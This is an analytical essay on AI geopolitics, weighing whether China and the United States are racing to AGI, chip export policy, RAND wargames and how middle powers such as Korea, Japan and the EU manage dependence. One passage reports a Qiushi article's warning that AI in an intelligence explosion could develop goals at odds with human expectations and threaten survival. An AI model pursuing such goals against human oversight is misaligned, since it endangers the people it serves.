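The plan's next sentence is probably a better guide to Chinese priorities. The planners want general-purpose language models and industry-specific models to develop together, with valuable applications driving improvements. Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) calls the plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued", considering how well Chinese AI companies are doing. The planners are much less subdued about technology in general. According to MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026), they promise "extraordinary measures" to make China a leader in fields including AI and quantum technology.

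English-language news can add to the confusion about what China is trying to build. VOA's *US and China take different paths on super intelligence regulation* describes the October guidelines as promoting "super intelligence", but only because the Trump administration prefers that term for AI in general.

### Where the money and effort go

In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Kyle Chan (2026) of the Brookings Institution told a congressional committee that Chinese policymakers want AI to boost a wide range of industries and aren't aiming for AGI. Chan sees China running several other AI races, in efficiency, adoption and physical machines.

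Spending is his clearest evidence. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. As of April 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion that year. Other Chinese companies also spend on AI, but not enough to make up the difference.

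Chinese companies therefore work hard to get more out of each chip. Many of their models use a design called mixture of experts, in which only some of the model's parameters are active for each piece of text. The companies also store parameters as less precise numbers, which saves memory and computing power but lowers quality somewhat. American companies use the same techniques, but Chan says efficiency is more central to Chinese research, largely out of necessity.

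Open-weight models are the main way Chinese AI spreads abroad. On Hugging Face, Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads, and developers have built more new models on them. Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. A company that releases its models openly probably doesn't expect the next one to give China lasting dominance, since it would be foolish to let Americans download such a model. But it may still want AGI, because giving models away helps a company that is behind attract users and developers who would otherwise pay the leader.

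China's advantages in robotics and automation are easier to see. The robot maker Unitree says it made over 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and robotics is a key target of a new $138 billion state venture capital fund. McDonald and Burrows count 18 fully automated port terminals in China and another 27 under construction. But Chan says the American companies Waymo and Tesla are widely seen as the leaders in self-driving technology.

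The armed forces are part of the same effort. Janes, a defence intelligence company, reports that the five-year plan prioritises "intelligentised" warfare, with an emphasis on AI, unmanned systems and autonomous systems. Even if China cared only about deploying AI, it could still be a serious military threat to its neighbours.

All this is better evidence of China's goals than of its achievements. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* finds it unclear whether China is ahead of the United States in AI adoption, because surveys comparing the two countries contradict each other. Qian complains that Americans often mistake ambitions in central policy documents for capabilities China already has. Rebecca Arcesati warns in *China's next five-year bet on AI* that embracing AI so completely doesn't guarantee success.

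The Chinese programme that most resembles the Manhattan Project is the effort to make nearly everything in the semiconductor supply chain domestically, and Chan makes that comparison. Nvidia had at least 90% of the Chinese AI chip market before 2023, but by 2025 Chinese chips had nearly 41%. Huawei expected to make 750,000 of its latest AI chips in 2026, and Cambricon, another Chinese company, planned to deliver 500,000 of its own. These chips are much weaker than Nvidia's best, so the numbers overstate how much computing power China will gain. If the programme succeeds, China will be able to use the chips for any purpose, including a race to AGI.

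### The Chinese who want AGI

Many heads of Chinese AI companies are much more enthusiastic about AGI than their government appears to be in its plans. Chan calls this a puzzle in his newsletter, High Capacity. He writes that many of them talk openly and often about pursuing AGI, and gives a 2024 interview with DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as an example. President Xi Jinping met Liang in 2025, so the leadership presumably knows that Liang is pursuing AGI. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, went further in a speech at the company's Apsara conference in September 2025, where he described AGI as a starting point and superintelligence as the goal.

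In 2026 the discussion turned to AI that improves itself. In March Luo Fuli, who leads the development of Xiaomi's MiMo models, said she expected "self-evolution" to be the field's most important development over the following year, and that researchers had begun to see a practical way to achieve it. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reports that she was speaking to a room full of important policymakers and investors at China's leading state-backed technology event.

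By November, Zhipu was saying it wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist had called self-improving AI "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs (2026), who collected these remarks in *Trump on superintelligence*, has the impression that Chinese AI companies now take AGI seriously but not superintelligence. Wu's speech is an obvious exception. Companies can also make these statements without committing to anything. Companies everywhere talk up their next model to attract investors and staff, and "self-training" could mean anything from a model that writes its own practice questions to one that replaces the research team.

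State-funded researchers are also interested in AGI, but many want to reach it by another route. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025), a CSET study, found that China's top state-funded AI institutes were exploring alternatives to large language models, including embodied AI, in which a system learns by acting in the world. Large models still received a significant part of Chinese AI investment. In CSET's *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, the AI scientist Song-Chun Zhu argues that instead of copying the American approach, China should explore several paths at once, such as modelling human thought and learning from small amounts of data.

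If one of these alternatives worked, it might need far fewer chips than the American approach, and Americans who judge China's progress by its chips and language models could overlook it. So far, though, large models trained with huge amounts of computing power have produced most of the advances that make people talk about AGI.

Local governments also have programmes with AGI in their names, but the names can be misleading. The city of Beijing has published measures to promote 通用人工智能, the phrase used in the five-year plan. Chan found that they contain the usual support for computing power, data, models and applications, but no preparations for a radical transformation of society. He says the measures seem to use "AI" and "AGI" almost interchangeably.

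In November 2026, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that in an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. jacquesthibs reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The article didn't call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change in policy. Still, it shows that at least some people close to the leadership have considered an intelligence explosion, the idea on which the American case for racing depends.

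### Does China not believe in AGI, lack the chips or race in secret?

One explanation for China's behaviour is that its leaders don't believe in AGI, or at least don't think it will arrive suddenly and decide who dominates the world. This fits the half-sentence in the five-year plan, the deployment targets and the modest budgets. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) makes a similar argument, that the government puts long-term development first. The explanation fits officials well, but not Liang, Wu or whoever wrote the *Qiushi* article.

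Another possibility is that China would like to race for AGI but can't, and is presenting that constraint as a choice. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, describes a growing and "self-serving" argument among Chinese technologists and officials that large language models aren't the best path to follow. That argument would appeal to a country short of chips. Zhipu's delay of new models for lack of chips also fits this explanation, since it suggests that the company would train more ambitious models if it had the means.

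The chip shortage may have strengthened the Chinese government's preference for deploying AI, but can't have created it. China's 2017 AI plan already called for using AI in manufacturing, health care and public services, five years before the sweeping American chip controls of October 2022. The name "AI Plus" also echoes "Internet Plus", a 2015 programme to spread the internet through the economy.

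China may be racing in secret. A government that expected superintelligence to bring dominance, and feared an American attack on its data centres, would have good reason to talk about factories and hospitals rather than AGI. The October guidelines also promise to use China's state-led "new nationwide system" to develop landmark products faster, and the same system could serve an AGI project. But a lack of evidence for a secret project can't count as evidence of secrecy, because then no Chinese behaviour could ever show that this explanation was wrong.

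Americans have misjudged a rival before by inferring its plans from what it could build. In the late 1950s, according to a Foreign Policy essay summarised by Minval Politika, the US Air Force looked at what Soviet factories could produce and wrongly predicted that the Soviet Union would have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1960, hundreds more than the United States planned to deploy. Treating China's shortage of chips as proof that it doesn't want AGI would be the opposite mistake.

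A secret race should leave traces that outsiders can look for:

| Possible sign of a secret race | Evidence up to late 2026 |
|---|---|
| The state concentrates computing power on one or two projects | Weak. The five-year plan includes feasibility studies for very large clusters, but also aims to make computing cheaper for small firms. |
| Leading companies stop publishing their models and methods | Mostly absent. Many Chinese companies still release open-weight models with detailed technical reports, though not all do. |
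| The best researchers move to a state project | No clear sign. DeepSeek and other private companies still build the best-known models. |
| The government restricts researchers' travel | Present, but ambiguous. |

The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities were advising leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. Officials worried that the travelers might give away secrets or that American authorities might detain them. A government hiding an AGI project would give this advice, but so would one that wanted to protect valuable companies. Travel limits would be much stronger evidence of a hidden AGI project if they came with a sudden end to open-weight releases.

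The size of Chinese labs is another reason to doubt that China is secretly racing to build AGI. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had about a twentieth as many employees as Anthropic, according to Qian, and leading Chinese labs pay roughly an eighth of what American ones do. A government determined to win would probably have started by increasing staff and pay. A secret project can start small, but one large enough to overtake the American companies would need so many chips that their absence from the commercial market would be hard to hide.

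On this evidence, officials seem to prefer deployment for its own sake, while some of the leading companies want AGI but lack the chips to pursue it at full speed. A secret national race is the least well supported of the three explanations. Rendall and colleagues also conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". But Chinese leaders could change their minds quickly if they came to share the *Qiushi* article's view of how powerful AI might become, or if they thought an American company was about to reach superintelligence.

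The growing supply of Chinese chips should make China's intentions easier to judge. If officials prefer deployment, most of the new computing power should go to running existing models for factories, offices and phone users. If a lack of chips has been holding AI companies back, their training runs should grow as soon as they can get more. If Huawei and Cambricon produce chips in large numbers while Zhipu and DeepSeek still can't buy enough, the chips must be going to other users.

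## What the United States is pursuing

American companies are racing to build AGI. The US government helps them by removing regulations, buying their products and promoting them abroad, but it has no publicly known AGI project. It has even let Nvidia sell powerful chips to China, which would be odd if it expected whoever builds superintelligence first to dominate the world. Most of what it has done since 2024 fits a contest over whose technology the world will use, which officials also call a race.

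### Who is doing the racing

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, who argues that the real race to AGI is between companies, most of them American. These companies would still compete for customers and staff if China gave up on AI.

The government funded and directed the original Manhattan Project, but it is a small customer for today's AI companies. According to *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), the Pentagon's awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI are capped at $200 million each. Even if every company received the full amount, the $800 million total would be about 0.12% of the $650 billion that four technology giants planned to spend in 2026.

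Today's AI companies can also refuse the government. In late 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over limits on military use of Anthropic's models. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* treats the dispute as a sign that AI companies and the state have no settled relationship.

The distinction may not reassure Chinese leaders much, because Washington could demand access to a superintelligence built by an American company or take it over. But the distinction matters for anyone who wants to slow the race, because an agreement between governments would do little unless Washington could also restrain the companies.

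### What came of the "Manhattan Project"

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission came closest to proposing a state-led race. The first of its 32 recommendations in November 2024 was a programme to acquire AGI, according to the news site MeriTalk. The Commission described AGI as systems that would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task", which is closer to what most writers call superintelligence.

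The Commission said much less about how the programme would work. Commissioner Michael Kuiken said in Axios' *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) that the United States had to be the first mover and that the government would need contracts with AI companies. He added that the Commission had "sort of left that to the executive branch".

Two years later, there is no public sign of such a programme. The Commission's top recommendation in November 2025 was instead a new federal agency for economic statecraft, according to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*. The agency would bring together the offices that enforce export controls and sanctions.

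The Chinese news site Guancha (2026) reported that in August 2026 Kuiken, by then the Commission's vice chair, told Reuters that the Commission's most important recommendation was a national data strategy. The Commission argued that American AI companies had nearly used up the open internet as training data, while China was collecting data from factories and other businesses that web crawlers can't reach. This data is especially useful for robots and self-driving cars. Kuiken may still want an AGI programme, but his new priority has more to do with applying AI.

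The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission published its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) on 18 November. The report's two technology chapters cover data and the layers of technology from chips to model weights. The Commission also warned that China's armed forces were seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips, according to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026).

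The government has one AI programme that it compares to the Manhattan Project, the Genesis Mission. Trump launched it by executive order in November 2025 and put the Department of Energy in charge. The programme is meant to train scientific models on the government's research data and build AI agents that test hypotheses. It could produce very capable systems, but it is mainly a plan to use AI in science.

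### The AI Action Plan

The administration published its main strategy, "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan", in July 2025. It opens by stating that the United States is in a race to achieve global dominance in AI. Max Scott, a former US diplomat, counts over 90 federal actions in the plan. In *Beyond the Space Race*, he asks whether the race has a finish line.

Much of the plan aims to get people to use AI. The White House argues that slow adoption, especially in large organisations, holds the country back more than a lack of models or tools. It wants places where companies can test AI under relaxed rules, and standards for using it in fields such as health care, energy and farming. It also wants the armed forces to adopt AI faster and American companies to export to allies complete AI packages, from chips to applications.

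Many of these aims resemble those of China's AI Plus initiative. *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, argues that the US plan brings American policy closer to the Chinese model, because Washington now wants influence over every layer of AI technology. It also describes an unresolved conflict between Washington and states such as California and New York, which have passed their own AI laws.

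Other parts of the plan would help either strategy. The same data centres and power stations can serve hospitals or train a superintelligence, and lighter regulation helps a company that wants to build AGI as much as one that sells accounting software. The plan alone is therefore not enough to determine what the administration wants.

Its officials have been clearer. Transformer reports that Sriram Krishnan, who advised the White House on AI, dismissed talk of AGI arriving soon as harmful and "effectively proven wrong". Like Sacks, he wanted the United States to win through exports and adoption. But he said this before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and Trump himself now talks about "super intelligence", so the remark may no longer reflect thinking in the White House.

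### Selling chips to the rival

The government's decisions about chips are harder to explain as part of a race to AGI. In April 2025 it banned exports of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with earlier controls. A few months later it let sales resume, just as it was publishing a plan to win the race. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) points out this contradiction.

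In December 2025 Trump went further, saying Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, a much more powerful chip that can also train large models. The US government would take 25% of the revenue.

The earlier estimates suggest that each doubling of compute is worth about three months. If the sales doubled Chinese companies' compute, they would shorten an American lead of four to eight months by about three. An official who thought a few months could decide the world's future would be unlikely to accept that loss in return for a share of Nvidia's revenue. The decision to permit the sales is evidence of what the administration wanted, even if Nvidia sold few of the chips.

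A supporter of racing could still defend the decision. Sacks argues that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have more reason to build its own. If Chinese companies buy from Nvidia, Huawei loses sales that would help pay for better chips, which might slow China down in the long run. But this defense works only if the contest lasts for years. If superintelligence arrives in 2028, a weaker Huawei in 2032 would come too late to justify strengthening China now.

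The H200 decision is weaker evidence of what the administration wants instead. It may have wanted the revenue, a bargaining chip in trade talks or Chinese dependence on American technology. Modern Diplomacy's *The Power of the AI Chip* (2026) interprets the decision as a signal of power.

Other parts of the government want stricter controls. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from using Nvidia chips remotely through data centres in countries such as Malaysia. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and members of Congress had complained that the department was doing too little to keep chips from China. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that members of both parties also want tighter controls in the annual defence bill, after a scandal over Nvidia's links to a customer accused of helping China get restricted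 chips.

Members of Congress also worry about losing the contest over adoption at home. In a joint report from November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American businesses already widely use Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best. The committee compares them to equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, which small American phone networks kept buying after a 2012 security warning. Replacing that equipment later cost taxpayers billions of dollars. The committee's first group of recommendations is about building an American alternative, since the United States has no open-weight model that competes on both price and performance.

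### No brakes, but a voluntary accord

Trump has refused to slow AI down. Rendall and colleagues quote his claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which leaves winning undefined. In September 2026, after Amodei called for the industry to pace its progress, Trump answered that a strong and smart president was the only guardrail AI needed. He later promised never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press' *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026).

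On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee them, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). He called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. An auditor might still find problems that a company had missed or hidden.

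The accord doesn't commit the companies to developing AI more slowly. A president can refuse to slow AI development without entering the state in a race to AGI, because the work can be left to the companies. In practice, though, the companies will move as fast as competition pushes them.

Congress may take a different view in 2027. Democrats won both houses in November and have promised to investigate AI companies and chip exports. Lau and colleagues cite an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote. That suggests pressure for more regulation, but voters who dislike data centres don't necessarily want their country to give up a lead over China.

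### What if a state race began?

RAND has studied how American policymakers might respond if China did start racing. In its "Day After AGI" exercises, participants face an imaginary crisis at a meeting run by someone playing the national security adviser. They discuss options their staffs have prepared and recommend what the president should do. Predd and colleagues describe six runs of one scenario, "Two Moonshots", in an October 2025 report.

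In the first turn, participants learn from US intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company claims to have passed a threshold that amounts to AGI and asks for direct government support.

Participants had to judge whether either claim was believable before deciding what to do. They also debated what was holding American companies back. Many wanted more capital investment and looser energy regulations, and they considered giving the companies access to sensitive or even classified data.

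Participants' recommendations depended on how valuable they thought it was to be first. Those who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Those more worried about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to slow China down or speed up the United States. Those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China.

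This fits the game-theory models, in which a larger prize makes restraint harder. It also suggests that a president's advisers could read the same intelligence and recommend opposite policies. Participants wanted the government to be able to determine quickly whether AGI would give its owner a lasting advantage. That is a sensible goal, but experts have studied the question for years without settling it.

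The exercises can't show that a race is coming, because RAND wrote the Chinese programme into the scenario and gave it a budget about 11 times what Alibaba plans to spend on AI in a year. The participants advised only the American president, so the exercises couldn't test how China would react to an aggressive American response.

The direction of causation is also unclear. A belief in first-mover advantage may make people more aggressive, but people who already want to confront China may also find that belief more attractive. Nor can we infer from six discussions of an imaginary crisis how common each view is among the officials who would handle a real one.

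### How the race story took hold

Even if the state isn't racing to AGI, many people in Washington talk as if it were. *When the Chips Are Down* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lu, Snell and Hashim, 2026) explains this by arguing that technology companies promoted the story of a race with China because it helped them get what they wanted. Transformer's article, which one of the four wrote from the same research, brings together advertisements, testimony, policy submissions, government contracts, donations and officials' career histories, and compares the story with China's actual policies.

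Companies have used the story of a race with China to argue against regulation since at least 2018. That year, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. In 2024, a website paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that SB 1047, a California bill to require safety tests for powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI".

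Companies also cite competition with China when they ask the government for looser rules or more spending. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its suggestions for the AI Action Plan and invoked it in every proposal, including one to loosen copyright rules on training data. Palantir and Scale AI urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China, and both won large defence contracts. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes similar appeals to competition from Anthropic and Google.

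This method is good at showing who told the race story and who stood to gain, but not how much the lobbying changed, because officials might have reached the same decisions without it. Anthropic used competition with China to argue for stricter chip controls, while Nvidia said America would win by selling its technology to the world. The Biden administration mostly took the first approach and the Trump administration has leaned towards the second, so the race story doesn't lead to any one policy on chips.

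In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, technology analyst Paul Triolo attributes the chip controls more to two converging ideas than to sales pitches. AI safety researchers saw computing hardware as something governments could restrict to prevent misuse of AI, and US policymakers believed America could hold back its rivals by controlling "choke points" in the supply chain.

In Triolo's account, researchers first worried about anyone misusing AI, and between 2021 and 2022 they came to worry about China in particular. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, linked advanced computing to national security in a speech in autumn 2022, around the time of the sweeping chip controls. Several officials who worked on the controls had come from CSET, the Georgetown research centre. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had written about decisive strategic advantage years earlier. According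 to Triolo, Bostrom was discussing how openly people should develop AI, and others later applied the idea to rivalry between great powers.

Triolo explains well how an idea can change as it moves from researchers to governments. His 2025 claim that the leading Chinese AI developers have little or no connection to the military is less convincing, because the Commission warned in 2026 about Chinese military demand for Nvidia chips. The Commission is known for its hard line on China, so its warning needs checking too. Still, chip controls could make sense for military reasons even if nobody ever built AGI.

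### Can an interested source be right?

Many officials seem to believe the race story sincerely. In January 2025, two Axios journalists wrote that Biden's senior advisers were unusually blunt about it in private, and that their every move was meant to keep China from winning in AI. If the story had been only a public excuse, the advisers would probably have repeated it less in private.

Companies weren't the only ones to spread it. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025) reviewed academic and policy writing and found that the idea of an AI cold war came largely from state actors and policy commentators, who saw AI as a matter of national security because it has both civilian and military uses. Governments were worrying about their rivals' technology long before OpenAI existed.

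Whether the companies are sincere doesn't settle whether they are right, but some of their claims are easy to check. Alexandr Wang told Congress that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Kyle Chan's figures on company spending suggest the opposite, though Wang may have been counting something else, such as military budgets. But Chinese companies have stayed within months of the American frontier, so warnings about a capable rival had some basis.

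The critics have connections too. Hashim edits Transformer, whose main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), also funded CSET and RAND, two of the organisations whose influence the article describes. Transformer discloses this. These connections don't make the article wrong, just as Wang's contracts don't make him wrong.

An exaggerated story can become true if the other side believes it. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the White House released its Action Plan. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant told her group that the plan's opening line about global dominance made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety rules.

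## What countries without a leading AI programme choose

Most countries can't enter a race to AGI even if their governments want to. Chatham House, a London think tank, calls many of them middle powers, meaning they can't compete with the United States or China in AI but still want a say in how people build and use it. They have to decide which foreign companies and governments to depend on, and for what. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) sets out four ways of doing this.

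### Why nearly every country depends on another

Frontier AI costs more than countries without a leading AI programme are willing to pay. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), five American companies may spend over $700 billion in 2026, much of it on AI infrastructure, while many national projects elsewhere cost a few billion.

More money wouldn't be enough either, because parts of the supply chain have only one important supplier. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of those chips, and China processes most of the world's rare earths. In *The Great AI Game*, Späth (2026) concludes that states can only choose between forms of "managed dependency". They decide whom to rely on, spread the risk where they can and negotiate the terms. This works for cloud computing, which several companies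 sell, but a country that needs something only one company makes has to accept that company's terms or go without.

Späth is fairly optimistic about countries without a leading AI programme. He thinks the United States and China are in a race where coming second is a serious loss, but other countries can get most of what they need, such as logistics software or automated factories, by adapting open-weight models. He accepts that this depends on open models continuing to catch up. If American companies found a reliable way to stop distillation, countries that had planned around open models might wait much longer for better ones.

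Customers of closed models can suddenly lose access. Brookings reports that in June 2026 a US export-control directive required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls.

### Specialise, align, share or hedge

A country that specialises tries to become indispensable in one part of the supply chain, then uses that position to get the models and computing power it lacks. Chatham House gives the Netherlands and Taiwan as examples, because of ASML and TSMC. Both show how valuable a niche can be, but their positions are hard to copy. TSMC was founded in 1987, long before governments had AI strategies, and nobody knows which companies will be as important in the 2030s.

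A country can also lose its niche. Google bought the British company DeepMind in 2014 for about $500 million. Chatham House now considers this a major strategic loss for Britain and wants governments to be able to block such sales. Even a country that keeps its company may not fully control it, since American export rules cover some chipmaking equipment that foreign companies make with American technology.

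The United Arab Emirates has aligned itself with the United States. It was the first foreign partner in Stargate, a $500 billion American data-centre programme, and offered money and cheap energy in return for American chips and models. Späth cites a 2025 announcement of a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The Stargate data centre there was still under construction in November 2025.

Chatham House calls alignment a bet that one superpower will remain willing and able to provide access. The June directive shows why the bet is risky. The UAE's data centres give it some protection, because taking back chips already in Abu Dhabi is harder than suspending an online service. But the UAE will need American permission to buy the next generation of chips.

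The European Union is the main example of sharing, in which countries pool their money and bargain together. In February 2025 it announced InvestAI, a plan to raise €200 billion, including €20 billion for very large computing centres called gigafactories. In July 2026 the European Commission invited bids to build up to seven of them. It offered up to €10 billion of EU and national money and hoped to attract at least €20 billion from private investors. The full €30 billion is only about 5% of what the five American companies may spend in one year. The first gigafactories probably won't open until mid-2028.

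Brookings blames much of the delay on governments competing over where the computers will go and whose companies will benefit. It contrasts two earlier European projects, Airbus and Gaia-X. Airbus was a company with its own finances and binding orders from customers, and it was responsible for delivering the aircraft. Gaia-X, which was meant to give Europe its own cloud infrastructure, had a standards association and little capital, and no single organisation was responsible for delivering a product. It never produced a competitor to the American cloud companies.

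Japan hedges by combining suppliers. It uses American chips and cloud services, works with Japanese telecoms companies and pays for Japanese-language models for government. Its AI Promotion Act is meant partly to help different systems work together. However, connecting products from rival suppliers costs money, and those suppliers' governments may become suspicious of one another's technology.

Japan's most ambitious project is Noetra, which 44 companies and organisations have invested in and a state research agency backs. It is developing models for robots and factories. It plans to have a model that handles many kinds of data around fiscal year 2028 and one for robots around 2030. Noetra plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so Japan would own the models but still depend on the United States for the hardware.

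### South Korea builds its own models

South Korea has tried harder than most to build competitive models itself. Its national project began in June 2025 and aimed to reach at least 95% of the performance of the leading global models, according to *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026). The government chose five teams and planned to eliminate them in stages.

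The government wanted Korean models that relied as little as possible on foreign ones. The Korea Herald's *LG, SKT, Upstage advance in Korea's sovereign AI project* reports that officials dropped Naver, an early favourite, because it had adapted existing foreign models instead of training its own from scratch. *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026) reports that in August 2026 they also dropped Motif, a start-up that had joined later, despite its strong results on international benchmarks. Three teams remain, and the government will choose two finalists in February 2027.

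The project has produced respectable models. The science ministry says Epoch AI added four Korean models from the first half of 2026 to its list of notable models. In 2025 the ministry counted eight from South Korea, 35 from China and 59 from the United States. These numbers measure how many models attracted attention, not their quality, and Brookings says the Korean models aren't as good as the best American and Chinese ones.

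The 95% target became harder to reach as foreign models improved. In October 2026 the government announced a separate frontier project with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) in funding, while the original project turned towards industrial and public uses. Lee (2026) reports in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos had made officials more aware of how fast AI was advancing. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said the country needed a frontier model to deal with cyber threats and solve problems that earlier systems couldn't.

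Two Korean academics doubt the plan. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University expects companies and public bodies to use the frontier model if it succeeds, which would leave little reason to continue the original project. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University points out that the original project was also supposed to produce a frontier model, and that next year's frontier will differ from today's.

According to *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026), the new project aims to compete with the leading Chinese open-source models. This is a further problem, because South Korea can download those models for almost nothing. The project would therefore mostly protect the country in case China stopped publishing them, since Korean engineers would have learned to train large models themselves. It would offer little protection against being cut off by the United States, because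 3.9 trillion of the 4.7 trillion won is for 10,000 chips from Nvidia, a US company.

South Korea also spends heavily on using AI. The Korea Times' *Science ministry's budget set at $22.5 bil. next year* (2026) reports that parliament approved 9.4 trillion won in 2027 funding for the science ministry's "AI transformation" programme, which covers data centres, chips and models for physical machines. A separate national fund had given AI-related companies over 8 trillion won in investment and other support by November 2026, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Public Growth Fund to invest over 10 trillion won in AI-related sectors*.

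### Using AI in existing industries

Several advisers think most countries should worry less about building models. In the Brookings article *What national AI plans get wrong and how to fix them*, Kerry and Mishra (2026) recommend choosing two or three industries in which a country is already strong. Norway could use AI to make offshore energy safer, and Bangladesh could use cameras and AI to check the quality of clothes. Over five to ten years, each country could move into related work that needs similar skills, such as making technical fabrics.

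The evidence comes from investments in AI companies between 2014 and 2025. Investors tended to fund AI in industries where a country already had experience, but this doesn't show that governments do better by following the same pattern. About 42% of the money went to a category that includes AI infrastructure, models and research, so investors also saw value in the underlying technology.

*The AI Arms Race and economic security* (Bennett School, University of Cambridge, 2026) recommends that governments first find out where they are most vulnerable, with help from people who know the industries, and then use public purchasing and competition law to reduce the risk. It criticises Britain for promoting its AI companies while signalling that it will be less strict with the dominant foreign ones.

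Vietnam is the article's example of a more coherent strategy. It supports FPT, a large domestic technology company, and research on local-language models, while working with foreign partners. It also treats public purchasing as a way to build up Vietnamese AI. The article gives no budget or results, so the example doesn't show that the strategy works.

Public purchasing could matter more than grants because governments buy so much. EU public authorities spend about €2 trillion a year on goods, services and building work. Spending 1% of that on European AI would come to €20 billion a year, twice the public money on offer for the gigafactories. The European Commission proposed a law in June 2026 that would let public bodies consider more than price when they buy cloud and AI systems, but Brookings doubts that it would change many decisions.

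Hospitals and offices could end up with worse software. Brookings would therefore concentrate on systems where foreign control is most dangerous, such as power grids, ports and telecoms networks. It also wants Europe, Japan and South Korea to open their public contracts to one another's companies, so that each company has more customers and competitors.

### What if one country does come to dominate?

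The main objection to all these strategies is that they assume the superpowers will keep trading and negotiating. If Aschenbrenner is right, a country that has spent ten years improving its factories could end up at the mercy of whoever builds superintelligence. It would need the winner to avoid a major war, keep control of its AI and then respect other countries' independence when nobody could force it to, and it has little influence over any of these.

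Fearon's argument about nuclear deterrence helps less here, because most middle powers have no nuclear weapons. Some have a nuclear-armed ally, but then their safety depends on that ally's willingness to defend them.

One reply is that dominance may never come. In another Chatham House paper, *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, Bego (2026) argues that military spending and distrust of foreign suppliers could help more countries develop competitive AI industries. If investors lost faith in frontier AI, attention might also shift to cheaper models and ways to use them. Bego calls these predictions speculative. They also concern the AI market, and a more competitive market wouldn't protect anyone from a superintelligence if one company still built it.

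Middle powers can also bargain with what they supply. American AI depends on Dutch lithography machines, Korean memory chips and Japanese materials. Brookings thinks these countries should make their mutual dependence with the United States more visible but not use it as a threat, since Washington could retaliate by restricting chips and cloud services.

This bargaining power works slowly. A Dutch embargo would take even longer to hurt American companies than a halt to Taiwan's chip production, because chip factories could keep using their existing machines. The embargo would matter a great deal in a ten-year contest but much less if an intelligence explosion took only months. *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* suggests building different leverage by owning advanced factories that frontier AI will need to make physical goods. Governments would have to modernise these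 factories before the United States built its own, and stop foreigners from buying them cheaply. But a country with superintelligence and plenty of robots might soon be able to replace the factories.

Leicht proposes that, if bargaining fails, allied countries build a frontier model together for about $500 billion. Over five years, that would be $100 billion a year, less than 1% of the EU's GDP. Europe, Japan and South Korea could afford it, but it is far more than they have agreed to spend on anything similar.

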